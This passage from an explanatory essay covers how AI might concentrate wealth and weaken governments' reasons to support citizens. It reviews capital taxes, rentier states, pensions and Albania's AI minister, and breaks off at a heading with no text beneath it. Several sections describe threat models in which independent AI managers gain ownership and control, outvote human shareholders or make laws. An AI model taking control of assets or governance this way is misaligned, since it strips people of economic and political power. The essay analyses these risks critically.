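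A tax on land and minerals does not slow growth or drive capital abroad, but it can't raise more than they earn, because nobody would want to own a field taxed at more than its rent. If land and minerals earned 5% of all income, the tax would pay for some public services but would do little to reduce the concentration of the remaining income.

Trammell and Patel find inheritance taxes more promising, and suggest combining them with grants to children who inherit little. Roughly half of what people leave behind is money they had saved in case they lived longer, so taxing it reduces saving by less than taxing people while they are alive. When Piketty returned to the subject in Crooked Timber's *Capital, Predistribution and Redistribution* (2016), he also began with inheritance, then turned to annual taxes on wealth, capital income and consumption.

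The tax has to be global because fast growth makes capital easier to move. Suppose two countries have equal amounts of capital, one raises its tax, and investors send all their new investment to the other. At a return of 5%, the low-tax country needs around a decade to have twice as much capital as the high-tax one. At 100%, it needs less than a year. Countries can put pressure on tax havens today because havens are small, but a haven that attracted most of the world's robot factories could soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI might help governments monitor one another and keep their promises, though they call this hope tenuous.

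### Does the capital share have to reach 100%?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income could rise a long way if capital became easier to substitute for labour, but says it would take much stronger assumptions for the share to approach 100%. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune that he sees no floor at 50% for the American labour share. A fall to 40% or 30% would still leave workers with a large part of income.

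Capital income can make wages a negligible share of all income only if people keep adding capital forever. They will do so only if an additional machine always earns enough to cover its depreciation and reward them for waiting. Albrecht puts the reward for waiting at 3–5% a year. Advanced chips can lose about 30% of their value in a year because newer ones make them obsolete. A machine that lost value that fast would have to earn at least 33% of its price every year, however many machines already existed. If a shortage of land, energy or anything else pushed the return below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital's share of income at 70% or 80%.

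Albrecht is right that the condition is demanding, but he overstates how demanding it is. A chip that loses value because next year's chip is better still does as many calculations as before, and its owner can replace it for less. Obsolescence costs an investor money, but it does not destroy productive capacity as rust or a burnt-out circuit does. His claim that labour becomes worthless when machines are perfect substitutes for it also fails in the table of hammers and hands, where machines are perfect substitutes and the wage stays at 0.50 throughout. Labour's share of income vanishes there only because the number of machines keeps growing.

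If capital earned 80% of the world's income, all the world's workers would share the remaining 20%, which would already be a great change for people who own no property. A further rise from 80% to 100% would matter more for long-run predictions than for them.

### Who really pays a capital tax

Albrecht's objection to the tax matters more in practice. If savers will spend their money unless they get a certain return after tax, a tax on capital leads them to build fewer machines, which lowers the wages of workers who need machines.

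The first table can show how large this effect might be. With 300 machines that need workers, each machine earns 0.125 a year and each worker 1.13. Suppose savers will not accept less than 0.125 after tax, and a government takes half of what machines earn. Savers cut back to about 183 machines, at which point each machine earns 0.25 before tax and the wage is 0.84. The tax raises 0.23 per worker, so even if the government gives workers all of it, they end up with 1.06, less than they had without the tax. A worldwide agreement would not help, because the missing machines were not built anywhere.

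The result is different if machines replace workers. Each of the 300 machines then earns 0.50, and savers still get 0.25 after the tax, twice what they require, so they keep building machines. The wage stays at 0.50 however many machines they build. The tax raises 0.75 per worker, which lifts a worker's income from 0.50 to 1.25.

Albrecht argues that the features of AI that would make wealth explode would also make a capital tax fail. The example suggests that the tax would fail only while wages depend on the amount of capital. Capital can grow without limit only if its return stays above what savers demand, and a government can tax part of the difference without stopping growth. The tax would still slow growth, perhaps by a lot. If machines return 20% a year and savers demand 5%, the economy in a standard growth model grows by 15% a year with no tax and by 5% with a 50% tax on the return.

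The best policy could reverse as automation advances. A heavy capital tax might hurt workers in the 2030s but become their main support later. A government would have to judge when the change had come, and one sign would be that investment no longer raised wages.

### Whether inequality is the right worry

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows obviously from their premises, several of which they leave unstated. For the conclusion to hold, he says, people must remain the main owners of capital, understand their investments well enough to make sensible decisions, and live under governments that can collect taxes. Everyone must also respect property claims of any size, eventually including whole galaxies. He doubts these conditions would last once machines are far more capable than people. He also finds it odd that an essay on who will accumulate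 capital considers charitable trusts but not AI systems.

Even if the conditions lasted, Mowshowitz would not mind the inequality much. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth, and a life without ageing, in a world where other people owned galaxies. Patel finds such fortunes hard to justify even if everyone else receives 10 million dollars a year. Their disagreement is partly about values, but both worry that rich people can turn wealth into political power, which they could use to abolish the annual payments that everyone else lived on.

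Mowshowitz also criticises the proposed remedies. He argues that an inheritance tax would collect little if medicine kept the rich alive. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments could require rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth, as American law requires of foundations, but Mowshowitz expects this would cause enormous waste. He opposes a wealth tax in present-day California because the people who owed it would leave and take their capital with them. But he thinks a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort in a fully automated economy, if someone were able and willing to collect it. Without such a tax, people with neither useful work nor capital would depend on charity.

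### How people could own everything and still lose it

The AI researcher Beren Millidge gives a fuller argument for Mowshowitz's doubt that people would keep their capital. He imagines that people own all the capital when the age of AI begins, that AI systems can act independently and build up funds, and that everyone remains peaceful. He still expects the human share to shrink towards nothing, as happened to Europe's landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital and controlled the state, and they were well placed to make the huge investments that factories and railways needed. Within one or two centuries, they had become a minor force in most industrial countries.

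Owners lose control first inside companies. Shareholders know less about the business than its managers do, and someone who owns a sliver of a thousand companies has little reason to study any one of them, so in practice she can do little more than stop the worst abuses. Millidge expects the gap to widen when the managers are AI systems that work faster than their shareholders and cooperate easily with other AI systems. These systems could direct investment long before they owned anything, and Korinek's agency rents would give them a way to start acquiring assets.

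AI systems could also earn money honestly. Suppose people own all the computing power and rent it out at 10 dollars an hour. An AI system that can make 15 dollars from an hour of computing keeps 5. To collect that 5 dollars too, the owner would have to know how much each customer could earn and charge each a different price. Feudal landlords came close to this, because they knew roughly what a field would yield and set the rent accordingly. They could not do the same with a factory owner, who understood his business far better than they did. Millidge calls the income that owners fail to collect for this reason "value leakage".

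People who buy an index fund to own a little of everything may not keep up with economic growth, because the fund holds established companies. In an industrial revolution, much of the growth comes from firms that did not exist a few years earlier, and some of these need little outside money. A mill owner could start with a small loan and build each new mill from the profits of the last, without selling shares to outside investors such as landowners. If AI systems start companies in the same way, a person who owns an index fund will own a shrinking part of the economy.

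These gaps compound. If 1% of all new wealth went to newcomers each time the economy renewed itself, and the original owners regained none of it, their share would halve after about 69 rounds. Faster growth would shorten each round. The earlier table of compounding wealth also fits this case if people replace those who reinvest half and AI systems replace those who reinvest everything. People begin with 90% of all assets, and their holdings grow by 5% a year, slowed by their own spending, managers' mistakes and the new companies they missed. AI systems' assets grow by 10% a year. The human share falls to 69% after 30 years and to 36% after 60.

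People could keep a lasting share of wealth without capturing all new value if some of AI systems' wealth flowed back to them. Suppose 1% of people's wealth passed to AI systems each year, and governments took 5% of AI systems' wealth and gave it to people. If both sides' assets otherwise grew equally fast, people's share of the total would settle at about 83%. Millidge says that keeping ownership is essentially mathematically impossible unless people capture 100% of new value, but he leaves out such transfers.

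The aristocracy is also an imperfect comparison. The industrialists who overtook it had full property rights, while AI systems have none, so value that one investor loses still belongs to another person, such as a founder or an executive. Some aristocratic families also did well. The Grosvenors are still among the richest people in Britain because London spread over fields they owned. People who own whatever AI systems most need could be equally lucky.

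The outcome depends mostly on whether the AI managers share their owners' goals. If they did, people would have managers as able as any competitor's, and little reason to fear that the managers knew more than they did. Millidge thinks companies have little direct incentive to build independent agents when obedient ones are more useful, which makes his prediction less certain than his account of history suggests. He still expects independent agents to appear through mistakes, malice or a gradual loosening of control, and he wants governments to prevent AI systems from reproducing, trading and supporting themselves without human oversight.

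### When a smaller share does harm

In the example, people's wealth grows nearly 19-fold, from 90 to 1,681, while their share falls from 90% to 36%. If they want food, clothes and medicine that machines can produce in any quantity, the AI systems' larger fortune doesn't reduce what they can have. Millidge expects human living standards to rise during the decline. He compares the people of the future to the descendants of aristocrats, who have lost their families' power but have modern medicine.

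Pay can likewise rise while labour's share falls, as in the first example of 100 units, if output grows fast enough. In Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok assumes that without AI, output per person would grow by 2% a year and workers would receive 60% of it. If AI raised growth to 5%, labour's share could fall to about 45% after ten years and workers would still earn as much in total as they would have without AI. At 10% growth, it could fall to 28%. If it fell further, to 22.9%, a transfer of 5.3% of GDP would make up the difference, and a government could provide much of that by shifting taxes from payrolls to consumption.

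Marginal Revolution's totals depend on fast growth accompanying the displacement. If labour's share dropped to 28% while growth stayed at 2%, replacing workers' lost income would take 32% of GDP. The totals also don't show how the money is distributed. Trammell's Forethought essay raises the possibility that a few highly paid people, such as top entertainers, could receive most of the remaining wages. Payroll tax cuts also don't help people who no longer have jobs.

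A smaller share does harm people when they have to outbid machines for scarce things, as in the earlier energy example. Total wealth grows about 47-fold over the 60 years. If land prices rose as much, people could buy only about 40% as much land as before.

People also lose voting power. After 47 years AI systems own more than half of everything, and if their shares carried ordinary voting rights, they could outvote people at the typical company. They could then stop paying dividends and spend all the profits on new machines. People's wealth would keep growing on paper, but anyone who needed cash would have to sell shares, and the main buyers would probably be AI systems.

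The 19-fold gain goes only to people who owned something, so the quarter of Americans who have no wealth or are in debt would get none of it. A small share of a vast economy could still support them generously, but it would have to come from owners who didn't need their work, or from a government that could make those owners pay.

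## Whether governments would keep paying people they no longer need

People with neither wages nor property could still live well if a government taxed the owners of AI systems and shared out the money. Suppose people still win elections, command the army and write the budget, but most of the government's revenue comes from the profits of AI companies instead of from people's work. The government could afford to pay everyone, but it would have fewer reasons to do so.

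### What governments get from their citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy and the state even if no AI system rebels. People influence both deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, but also because neither can run without them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than elections do. It is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has needed people.

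Their example from the economy is a cup of coffee. A customer can buy one because farmers, scientists and baristas wanted to be paid, and she can afford it because she earns money from her own work. Consumers do most of the spending in the American economy, so companies mostly try to make what people want. If machines did her job and the baristas' jobs, she would have less to spend and companies would focus less on what she liked.

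Governments also need their citizens. They need taxes, staff and soldiers, and they need most people to obey the law without constant policing. The historian Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed rulers to make the state more responsive. A ruler who wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs police and clerks, who can refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising.

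AI could weaken each of these needs. Profits from AI could replace income tax, software could replace clerks, and drones and surveillance could replace many soldiers and police. A government with such tools might also detect a protest before it began. Kulveit and colleagues expect that rulers would then find it cheaper to take rights away, even if elections continued and human politicians still signed the laws. (AI systems that hold office themselves would raise further problems.)

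Paying everyone an income could make people weaker still. Governments now depend on their citizens' taxes, but if a government taxed AI companies instead and paid citizens an income, the citizens would depend on the government. A worker fired for joining a protest can look for another employer, but someone living on a basic income can't look for another government to pay it. Shareholders would have a similar problem, since shares are worth little if no court enforces their owners' rights. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, discusses in the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover* how property rights could erode.

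All this depends on AI becoming good enough to replace people in nearly every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving while governments still needed human soldiers, those soldiers would keep some of their bargaining power.

### When schools stop paying for themselves

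In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) reach a similar conclusion by asking why states began to treat ordinary people better. They give three reasons: moral and political ideas that spread after the Enlightenment, wealth and technology that made help affordable, and the advantage a state gained from having free, educated and prosperous citizens. AI would make help even more affordable, and its effect on ideas is hard to predict. But it would remove the advantage, because a state could become rich and powerful without educating anyone.

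Laine bases the argument on capital, which includes factories, data centres and software as well as money. Today a rich person still has to find talented people and persuade them to work for her. If she could run a thousand copies of an excellent AI engineer instead, money would buy results more easily and people without money would have nothing she needed. Whoever was ahead when the change came would then probably stay ahead, as Trammell and Patel also argue.

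AI could turn schooling from a gain into a loss for a government that cared only about revenue. Suppose an extra year of school costs the state 15,000 dollars and raises the pupil's earnings by 2,000 dollars a year for 40 years. At a tax rate of 30%, and ignoring interest, the state collects an extra 24,000 dollars in tax, for a net gain of 9,000. If competition from AI cuts the increase in earnings to 500 dollars a year, the state collects only 6,000 and loses 9,000. Drago and Laine therefore think that even if parents always want human teachers, the state would have lost its financial reason to pay for them.

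Drago and Laine add that countries compete. A government that taxed AI companies to pay for a basic income might fall behind one that let them reinvest everything. How far it fell behind would depend on the size of the payment. If two economies of equal size earn 20% a year on their capital, and one reinvests all of it while the other spends 2% of its income on its people, the first will be only 18% larger after 50 years. If the second spends 30%, the first will be 13 times as large. Competition would therefore discourage giving people a large share of national income much more than a small one, though in a very rich country 2% might be plenty to live on.

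### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Some states already get much of their income, usually from oil, without needing their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states. Many scholars believe oil tends to harm these states, an effect known as the resource curse. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* describes a literature of many hundreds of books and articles that links oil to autocracy, weak bureaucracy, civil conflict and slow growth. Drago and Laine named their "intelligence curse" after the resource curse.

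Oil states differ greatly in how they treat their people. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of just over $8,000 per person a year, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Eibl and Hertog (2023) report in *From Rents to Welfare* that child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to only 109, and the president's small circle kept the oil money.

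Oman's government had not always been generous. Sultan Said refused to spend the new oil money on his subjects, and told British diplomats that Britain had lost India because it educated the people. In 1968 he budgeted 75% for defence, 1.3% for health and 0.8% for education. By then Marxist rebels in the south wanted to overthrow the monarchy, and many of their followers cared less about Marx than about hunger and oppression. When a second group began organising in the main cities, Said's son Qaboos and his British backers deposed the sultan in July 1970.

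Qaboos decided that development would prevent a revolution. The number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973, and the number of pupils grew from 750 to 10,000 within months of the coup. Oil paid for both welfare and military force, so he did not have to choose between them. In 1975 defence and security still took 45% of a much larger budget, and by 1976 he had defeated the rebels.

### Measuring the effect of a revolt

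Oman might be a special case because Britain had so much influence there, so Eibl and Hertog tested their explanation on countries around the world from 1950 onwards. They counted a country as oil-rich if its oil income was consistently at least 500 dollars per person. They used expert ratings to find when each country first faced an organised mass movement that substantially threatened the regime, and they distinguished movements that wanted to take over the central government from separatist ones.

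To estimate what would have happened without the threat, Eibl and Hertog used generalised synthetic control. This method estimates the trends shared by countries without such movements and measures how closely each threatened country followed those trends before its movement appeared. It then projects that country's path as if no movement had appeared. The estimated effect is the gap between the projection and the real figures.

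| Average effect over 15 years | Share of young people in secondary school | Equality of access to health care (0 to 4 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Oil-rich, movement to take over the state | +15.0 points | +0.25 |
| Oil-rich, separatist movement | +0.4 points (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Oil-poor, movement to take over the state | −0.5 points (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

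Oman fits this pattern. A ruler facing a revolution has a reason to win people over, and oil gives him the money to do it. Separatists want their own state, so better clinics are less likely to satisfy them. A poor government may also be unable to afford both clinics and soldiers.

However, the result for schools rests on only nine threatened oil-rich countries, and revolts do not break out at random. A clear effect appeared for left-wing movements, which tend to demand redistribution, but not for religious or fascist ones. Eibl and Hertog measured schooling and health care, so their work provides no direct evidence about cash payments. It does give good reason to doubt that oil money alone makes rulers generous.

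Earlier research may have made oil states look worse than they are. Most studies compare countries with the same GDP per person. But oil raises GDP at once, while schools and hospitals take decades to build, so a newly rich oil state looks bad beside a country that became equally rich through its people's work. The oil state might still be doing better than it would have without oil.

### Norway had a democracy first

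Norway shared its oil money without a revolt forcing it to. Drago and Laine put its sovereign wealth fund at more than 1.7 trillion dollars, or over 300,000 dollars per person. They credit institutions that Norway had before it found oil. As the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden points out, the country was already a stable democracy with working courts, an active press and little corruption. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

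Drago and Laine contrast Norway with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where nearly three quarters of people live on less than $2.15 a day despite an estimated $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals. The contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because untapped minerals bring in no money until somebody digs them up, whereas Norway's fund holds shares and bonds. In a comment on *The Intelligence Curse*, Simon Lermen objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that institutions made the difference.

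The source of a government's revenue is a poor guide to how it will spend the money, at least when resources supply around a third of it. Drago and Laine report that oil supplies about 30% of Norway's state revenue and mining about a third of the Congo's, yet the two countries treat their people very differently. This is a difficulty for their suggestion to watch for the moment when government budgets start to look like those of resource-rich states.

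Norway is an imperfect model for a state that lives on AI. About 70% of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, so it still needs productive citizens. Norwegians also staff its ministries, courts and army, and AI might replace them in those jobs, which oil could not. Saudi Arabia's finances are a closer match, since about 75% of its revenue comes from oil. It has long provided subsidies and public jobs to many citizens, but they cannot vote their rulers out.

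### How many people share the money

The more people share a fund, the less each can get. A fund of 1.7 trillion dollars is about 310,000 dollars for each of Norway's 5.5 million people, but would be about 5,000 dollars for each of the 340 million people in the United States. Population cannot explain the difference between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, though, because their resource income per person was about the same.

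A government can also make each share larger by deciding that fewer people qualify. Only about a tenth of Qatar's residents are citizens. They receive the most generous benefits, while foreign workers do most of the work. A state funded by AI profits could pay its citizens well and still leave out migrants. It would have even less reason than Qatar to let migrants in, since it would not need their work. People in countries without AI companies would not qualify for these payments.

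Generous benefits do not always last in the Gulf either. Middle Eastern oil producers were trying to reform their finances when *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) asked Qataris to choose between competing subsidies and kinds of state spending. Their answers gave a clear and reliable ranking. A government could use such a ranking to protect what people valued most and to learn which benefits it could cut with the least protest.

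### When rulers gain by paying

Eibl and Hertog's explanation rests on a calculation that a selfish ruler could make. Suppose schools, clinics and pensions cost him 20 a year and reduce his risk of being overthrown. If he loses power, he gets nothing.

| Situation | Risk without payments | Risk with payments | Expected income without payments | Expected income with payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
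| Oil income of 100, strong rebels | 40% | 10% | 60 | 72 |
| Oil income of 100, quiet country | 5% | 1% | 95 | 79 |
| AI income of 1,000, quiet country | 5% | 1% | 950 | 970 |
| AI income of 1,000, near-total surveillance | 1% | 0% | 990 | 980 |

A ruler with an oil income of 100 pays people only if rebels are strong. With an AI income of 1,000, the same payments take up so little of his income that he makes them even when there is little unrest. But if surveillance and drones remove nearly all the danger of rebellion, he does better by paying nothing.

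Drago and Laine expect rulers to end up in the last row. They argue that AI will let governments spot almost every serious threat, and that cheap autonomous drones could make armed uprisings hopeless. They also doubt that a ruler who gives in to a revolt will stay generous afterward.

Oman's experience is more encouraging on that last point, as it suggests that benefits do not end as soon as the threat to the government does. The rebels had lost by 1976, yet child deaths were still falling decades later. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare to outlast the threat that produced it, because taking benefits away gives opponents a reason to unite. Surveillance might, however, stop those opponents from organising.

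The last row also shows that a rich ruler would save little by not paying people. Paying them costs him only 10 out of 1,000, so he would do it if he cared about them even slightly. In a poor country, feeding everyone could take most of the budget. The rich ruler would save more if people expected a fixed share of national income, or if demand from machines raised the price of land and energy, as in Korinek's model.

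Small payments may be worse for a government than none. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, find that sharing a large part of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while sharing a small part can trigger it. Of the methods they compare, paying people directly prevents conflict best. A small share may be risky partly because it gives people the means to fight for the rest without giving them enough to lose.

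### Pensioners already live on other people's work

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) suggest that the argument from incentives may be too fatalistic. Almost every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose work has little market value, including the poor, the disabled and, above all, the elderly. If governments paid only those they needed, these payments should be small or shrinking.

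Governments have long spent heavily on people who no longer work. Rich countries spend about 8% of GDP on public pensions on average, and Italy spends about 16%. In the United States, Social Security paid about $1.5 trillion, or around 5% of GDP, to some 68 million people in 2024. Most of them will never have another job, they cannot strike, and a revolt by American pensioners would not threaten the army. Yet Social Security has paid monthly benefits since 1940, under presidents of both parties, and politicians who suggest cutting them usually lose support.

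Trammell and Ho explain how such payments could last even if no one needed the recipients. When a rich person cheats on her taxes, courts funded by other taxpayers make her pay. Those taxpayers keep funding the courts partly because the courts would pursue them too if they stopped. Each taxpayer does best by paying as long as she expects the rest to uphold the system, even if the money goes to people who produce nothing.

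Patel's argument that AI systems would tolerate taxes, as workers do, relies on the same comparison. Pensions show that a society can keep supporting people who do not work. To show that it would also support nearly everyone, Patel, Trammell and Ho have to address some ways in which pensioners are a special case.

### When almost everyone is a pensioner

Most workers expect to become pensioners, so a 40-year-old who votes to protect pensions is protecting her own future income. She is also sparing herself the cost of supporting her parents. The owner of an AI company who paid for a basic income would have neither reason to support it, because he would never need it and the recipients would be strangers. Patel's AI taxpayers would not grow old and need it either.

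Past work also gives people a claim that others accept. The average retired American worker gets about $2,071 a month from Social Security in 2026. Supplemental Security Income, which supports elderly and disabled people with little money, requires no work history and pays a single person at most $994 a month from the federal government. So the United States does pay people who have never worked, but less than half as much. Children have a different claim as future workers, which would also disappear under full automation.

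However, the recipients of a universal payment would be a majority of voters. In the earlier economy of 100 people, the 95 who owned no AI systems would have 95% of the votes. Disabled people, by contrast, have to rely on the goodwill of a majority. In a working democracy, a universal payment should therefore be safer than today's disability benefits and perhaps safer than pensions. But democracy might not keep working once the government no longer needed its voters. Trammell and Ho note that industrial technology may have helped democracy by leading workers to move to cities and learn to read, which made strikes easier to organise.

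Cost need not be the main obstacle. Paying all 340 million Americans the average retired worker's Social Security benefit would cost about $8.4 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of GDP and five times the share that Social Security takes now. If AI made the economy four times larger and the payment stayed the same, the cost would fall to about 7% of GDP. But people would probably expect the payment to grow with the economy, and if it did, the cost would stay at about a quarter of GDP.

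Taxpayers who enforce the rules on one another can stop a single cheat, but they may not stop an agreement among all of them to quit paying. Suppose ten owners pay for everyone else. If one refuses, the other nine must pay more, which gives them a reason to take her to court, but if all ten want to stop, none has a financial reason to object. Trammell and Ho see this weakness in a system that relied on charity, which the wealthy could end by renegotiating among themselves. A tax is safer only as long as voters or officials outside the group of ten can insist on it.

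The law gives recipients less protection than many of them assume. Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, paid into Social Security for 19 years, but the United States stopped his pension after deporting him in 1956 for having belonged to the Communist Party. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) the Supreme Court upheld the decision and ruled that workers have no property right in future benefits. Congress can therefore change them, and in 1983 it raised the pension age for younger workers from 65 to 67. A basic income would be just as easy to change unless a constitution protected it. Even Alaska's dividend, which comes from a public fund, has depended on politicians' yearly decisions.

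Trammell and Ho describe a more drastic safeguard, in which the state would give each citizen some machines and a switch to direct them or turn them off. People could then withhold the machines' work, much as workers withhold their own in a strike. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that badly designed switches in critical infrastructure would be very dangerous, and they offer the idea mainly to show how far control over capital could go.

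### Fast and slow job losses

Workers could demand lasting payments while governments still needed them, but only if they saw the danger in time. In the interview with Patel, Imas pointed out that governments spent quickly during the COVID pandemic because it was an emergency. He thinks a sudden rise in unemployment of 2 or 3 percentage points would also count as one. He cited Andy Hall's observation that a 2% rise is enough to change politics completely.

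Imas worries more about a slow loss of good jobs. American telephone companies took from about 1920 to 1940 to replace their operators, although the technology already existed. The operators found other work, but at lower pay and often for fewer hours than they wanted. If AI displaced people in this way, unemployment might never rise fast enough to force a government to act, and workers would gradually lose their bargaining power.

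Compensation would be hard to agree on even then. Patel asked whether any politician could defend paying $200,000 a year to a laid-off Meta engineer when many people with jobs earned much less. An equal payment to everyone would be easier to defend, but the engineer would still lose most of her income, and taxpayers would also be paying people who had not lost their jobs. Economists can calculate what these schemes would cost, but they can say less about whether voters and politicians would keep them going. Imas told Patel that neither his own models nor Trammell's include politics.

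## Whether a government run by AI would keep paying people

Human politicians might lose their reasons to pay people, but voters in a working democracy could remove them from office. If AI systems took over some of the politicians' decisions, the security of the payments would depend on which of those decisions people could still reverse.

### Three degrees of AI rule

Suppose the law gives every adult $1,000 a month. In the first degree of AI rule, an AI system only advises on the budget. It might recommend cutting the payment to $800, but parliament would have to vote for the cut, and its members would later face the voters. Law and elections would protect the payment, as they protect pensions now. The main danger is that ministers would stop questioning advice from a system that understood the budget better than they did.

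In the second degree, an AI system makes decisions under laws that people can change. It could not lower the 1,000 dollars, but it might decide who counted as a resident and whose documents were good enough. If 10 million adults applied and it wrongly rejected 2% of them, 200,000 people would get nothing. The values it acquired in training would affect its decisions wherever the law left room for judgment. Courts could still overrule those decisions, and parliament could replace the system.

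An automated scheme in Australia, later known as Robodebt, caused a problem of this kind without advanced AI. It looked for people who had received too much welfare by spreading their yearly earnings evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and then lost her job seemed to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those when she was rightly receiving benefits. The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and in 2020 it agreed to refund 721 million Australian dollars.

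In the third degree, AI systems make the laws. A statute guaranteeing the payment would not protect people, because the systems could repeal it. The payment would continue only if the systems valued people's welfare or gained something by paying. Assadi's argument that AI systems would respect human property to keep their own secure relies on their self-interest.

A country could reach the third degree without changing its constitution. If parliament could still pass laws but the AI systems running the banks and the police could ignore them, those systems would be making the rules in practice.

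### Albania's AI minister

Albania already has an AI system as a minister. The system, Diella, began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use the government's website. The state's information technology agency, AKSHI, built it with Microsoft, using language models from OpenAI.

Prime Minister Edi Rama announced Diella's appointment that September. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) describes Diella's main task as overseeing public tenders, in which companies compete for government contracts, and assessing each bid independently. Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption". A system that really chose the winners would belong to the second degree, but it would decide which companies the state paid and have no say over pensions or benefits.

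Diella's legal position is much weaker than the title "virtual minister" suggests. Tirana Times reports that Article 3 of the president's decree gave Rama direct responsibility for Diella. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister* reports that the opposition called his responsibility for the virtual ministry unconstitutional. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* notes that the government will not delegate procurement to Diella alone.

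Progress since then has been slow. Delina Ibrahimaj, economy minister in the same cabinet, later said she aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, as the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports. By August 2026 the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

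By then, anti-corruption prosecutors had accused AKSHI's director and deputy director of working with criminal intermediaries to control tenders, according to Tirana Times' *A Structured Criminal Group Inside a National Security Institution* (2025). The alleged kickbacks included cash hidden in wine boxes, and a seizure order covers more than 40 million euros' worth of property and money. As of August 2026, prosecutors had not indicted anyone, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. But the accusations point to a weakness in any such system, because the people who decide what data the software receives and how it scores bids can still be bribed. An office that used AI to pay a basic income would have the same problem if corrupt officials kept the list of recipients.

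In November 2026 Rama announced a second procurement system, called Gjoni. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him saying that, contrary to early claims about Diella, the process will not be closed off and anyone with concerns will be able to check it by hand. Diella, Albania's AI minister, presented the new procurement model in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. So far Diella has been more visible presenting policy than making decisions.

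### A sharing rule that won a vote

Researchers have given AI systems more freedom in games with small sums of money. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), a project from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues had people play online in groups of four. In every round, one player, the head, received 10 coins, and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins. All four chose privately how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among the players.

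Suppose the head player puts in 5 of her 10 coins, and the other three players each put in the only 2 coins they have. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the three rules people had thought of divide it very differently.

| Players receive | Head player | Each other player |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to the coins they put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of their coins they put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

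To find a more popular rule, Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate how earlier players had played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, to search for the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. New groups of people then played under both the AI's rule and a rival rule, and voted on which one to play under again.

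The AI's rule won 66% of the votes against equal shares, 61% against the second rule in the table and 55% against the third. It had no clear lead over the third rule when the players started out most unequal. It also won 63% against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote.

The winning rule resembled the third one but gave almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. People seem to have liked that it punished free riders. Such a rule would be worrying in an automated economy, where someone without work might have nothing to put in. The experiment gives no evidence on how voters would treat such a person, because every player had coins.

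Koster and colleagues also tested a rule trained on simulated players who cared only about their own winnings. It paid the head player little, so real head players soon stopped contributing and the whole group earned less. Given the choice, 57% of people preferred the original AI rule. The head player had some protection because the fund depended on her coins and she could withhold them. People whose work nobody needed could still vote, if the government let them, but they could not put pressure on it by withholding their work.

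Koster and colleagues say their results do not support "AI government" and that elected people should decide whether to use such rules. Their system was therefore an adviser, which is the first degree of AI rule.

### Taxes learned in a simulation

In *The AI Economist*, a project at the software company Salesforce, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained simulated workers to do as well as they could after tax, while a simulated planner learned how to tax them. The simulation had no human voters. Each side kept changing the problem the other had to solve, which made the training unstable, so the workers first practised with random taxes and the planner joined in later.

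*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that in a simple economy with a known best tax schedule, the planner found that schedule to within statistical noise. In more complicated economies, Zheng and colleagues report that the planner beat the tax policies they compared it with. But the survey points out that the ranking of policies depends on how researchers define social welfare, and could change if people react in ways the simulation leaves out.

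How a planner's objective is defined can matter more to a poor person than the planner's skill. Suppose one tax schedule leaves two workers with 90 and 20, and another leaves them with 55 and 45. A planner that maximises total income picks the first, which totals 110 rather than 100. A planner that maximises the lower income picks the second, which more than doubles what the poorer worker gets. The same training method could produce either planner, or one that gave people nothing because its objective did not count them.

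*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021) states that the project's team does not endorse using the learned policies for actual policymaking.

### How language models divide money

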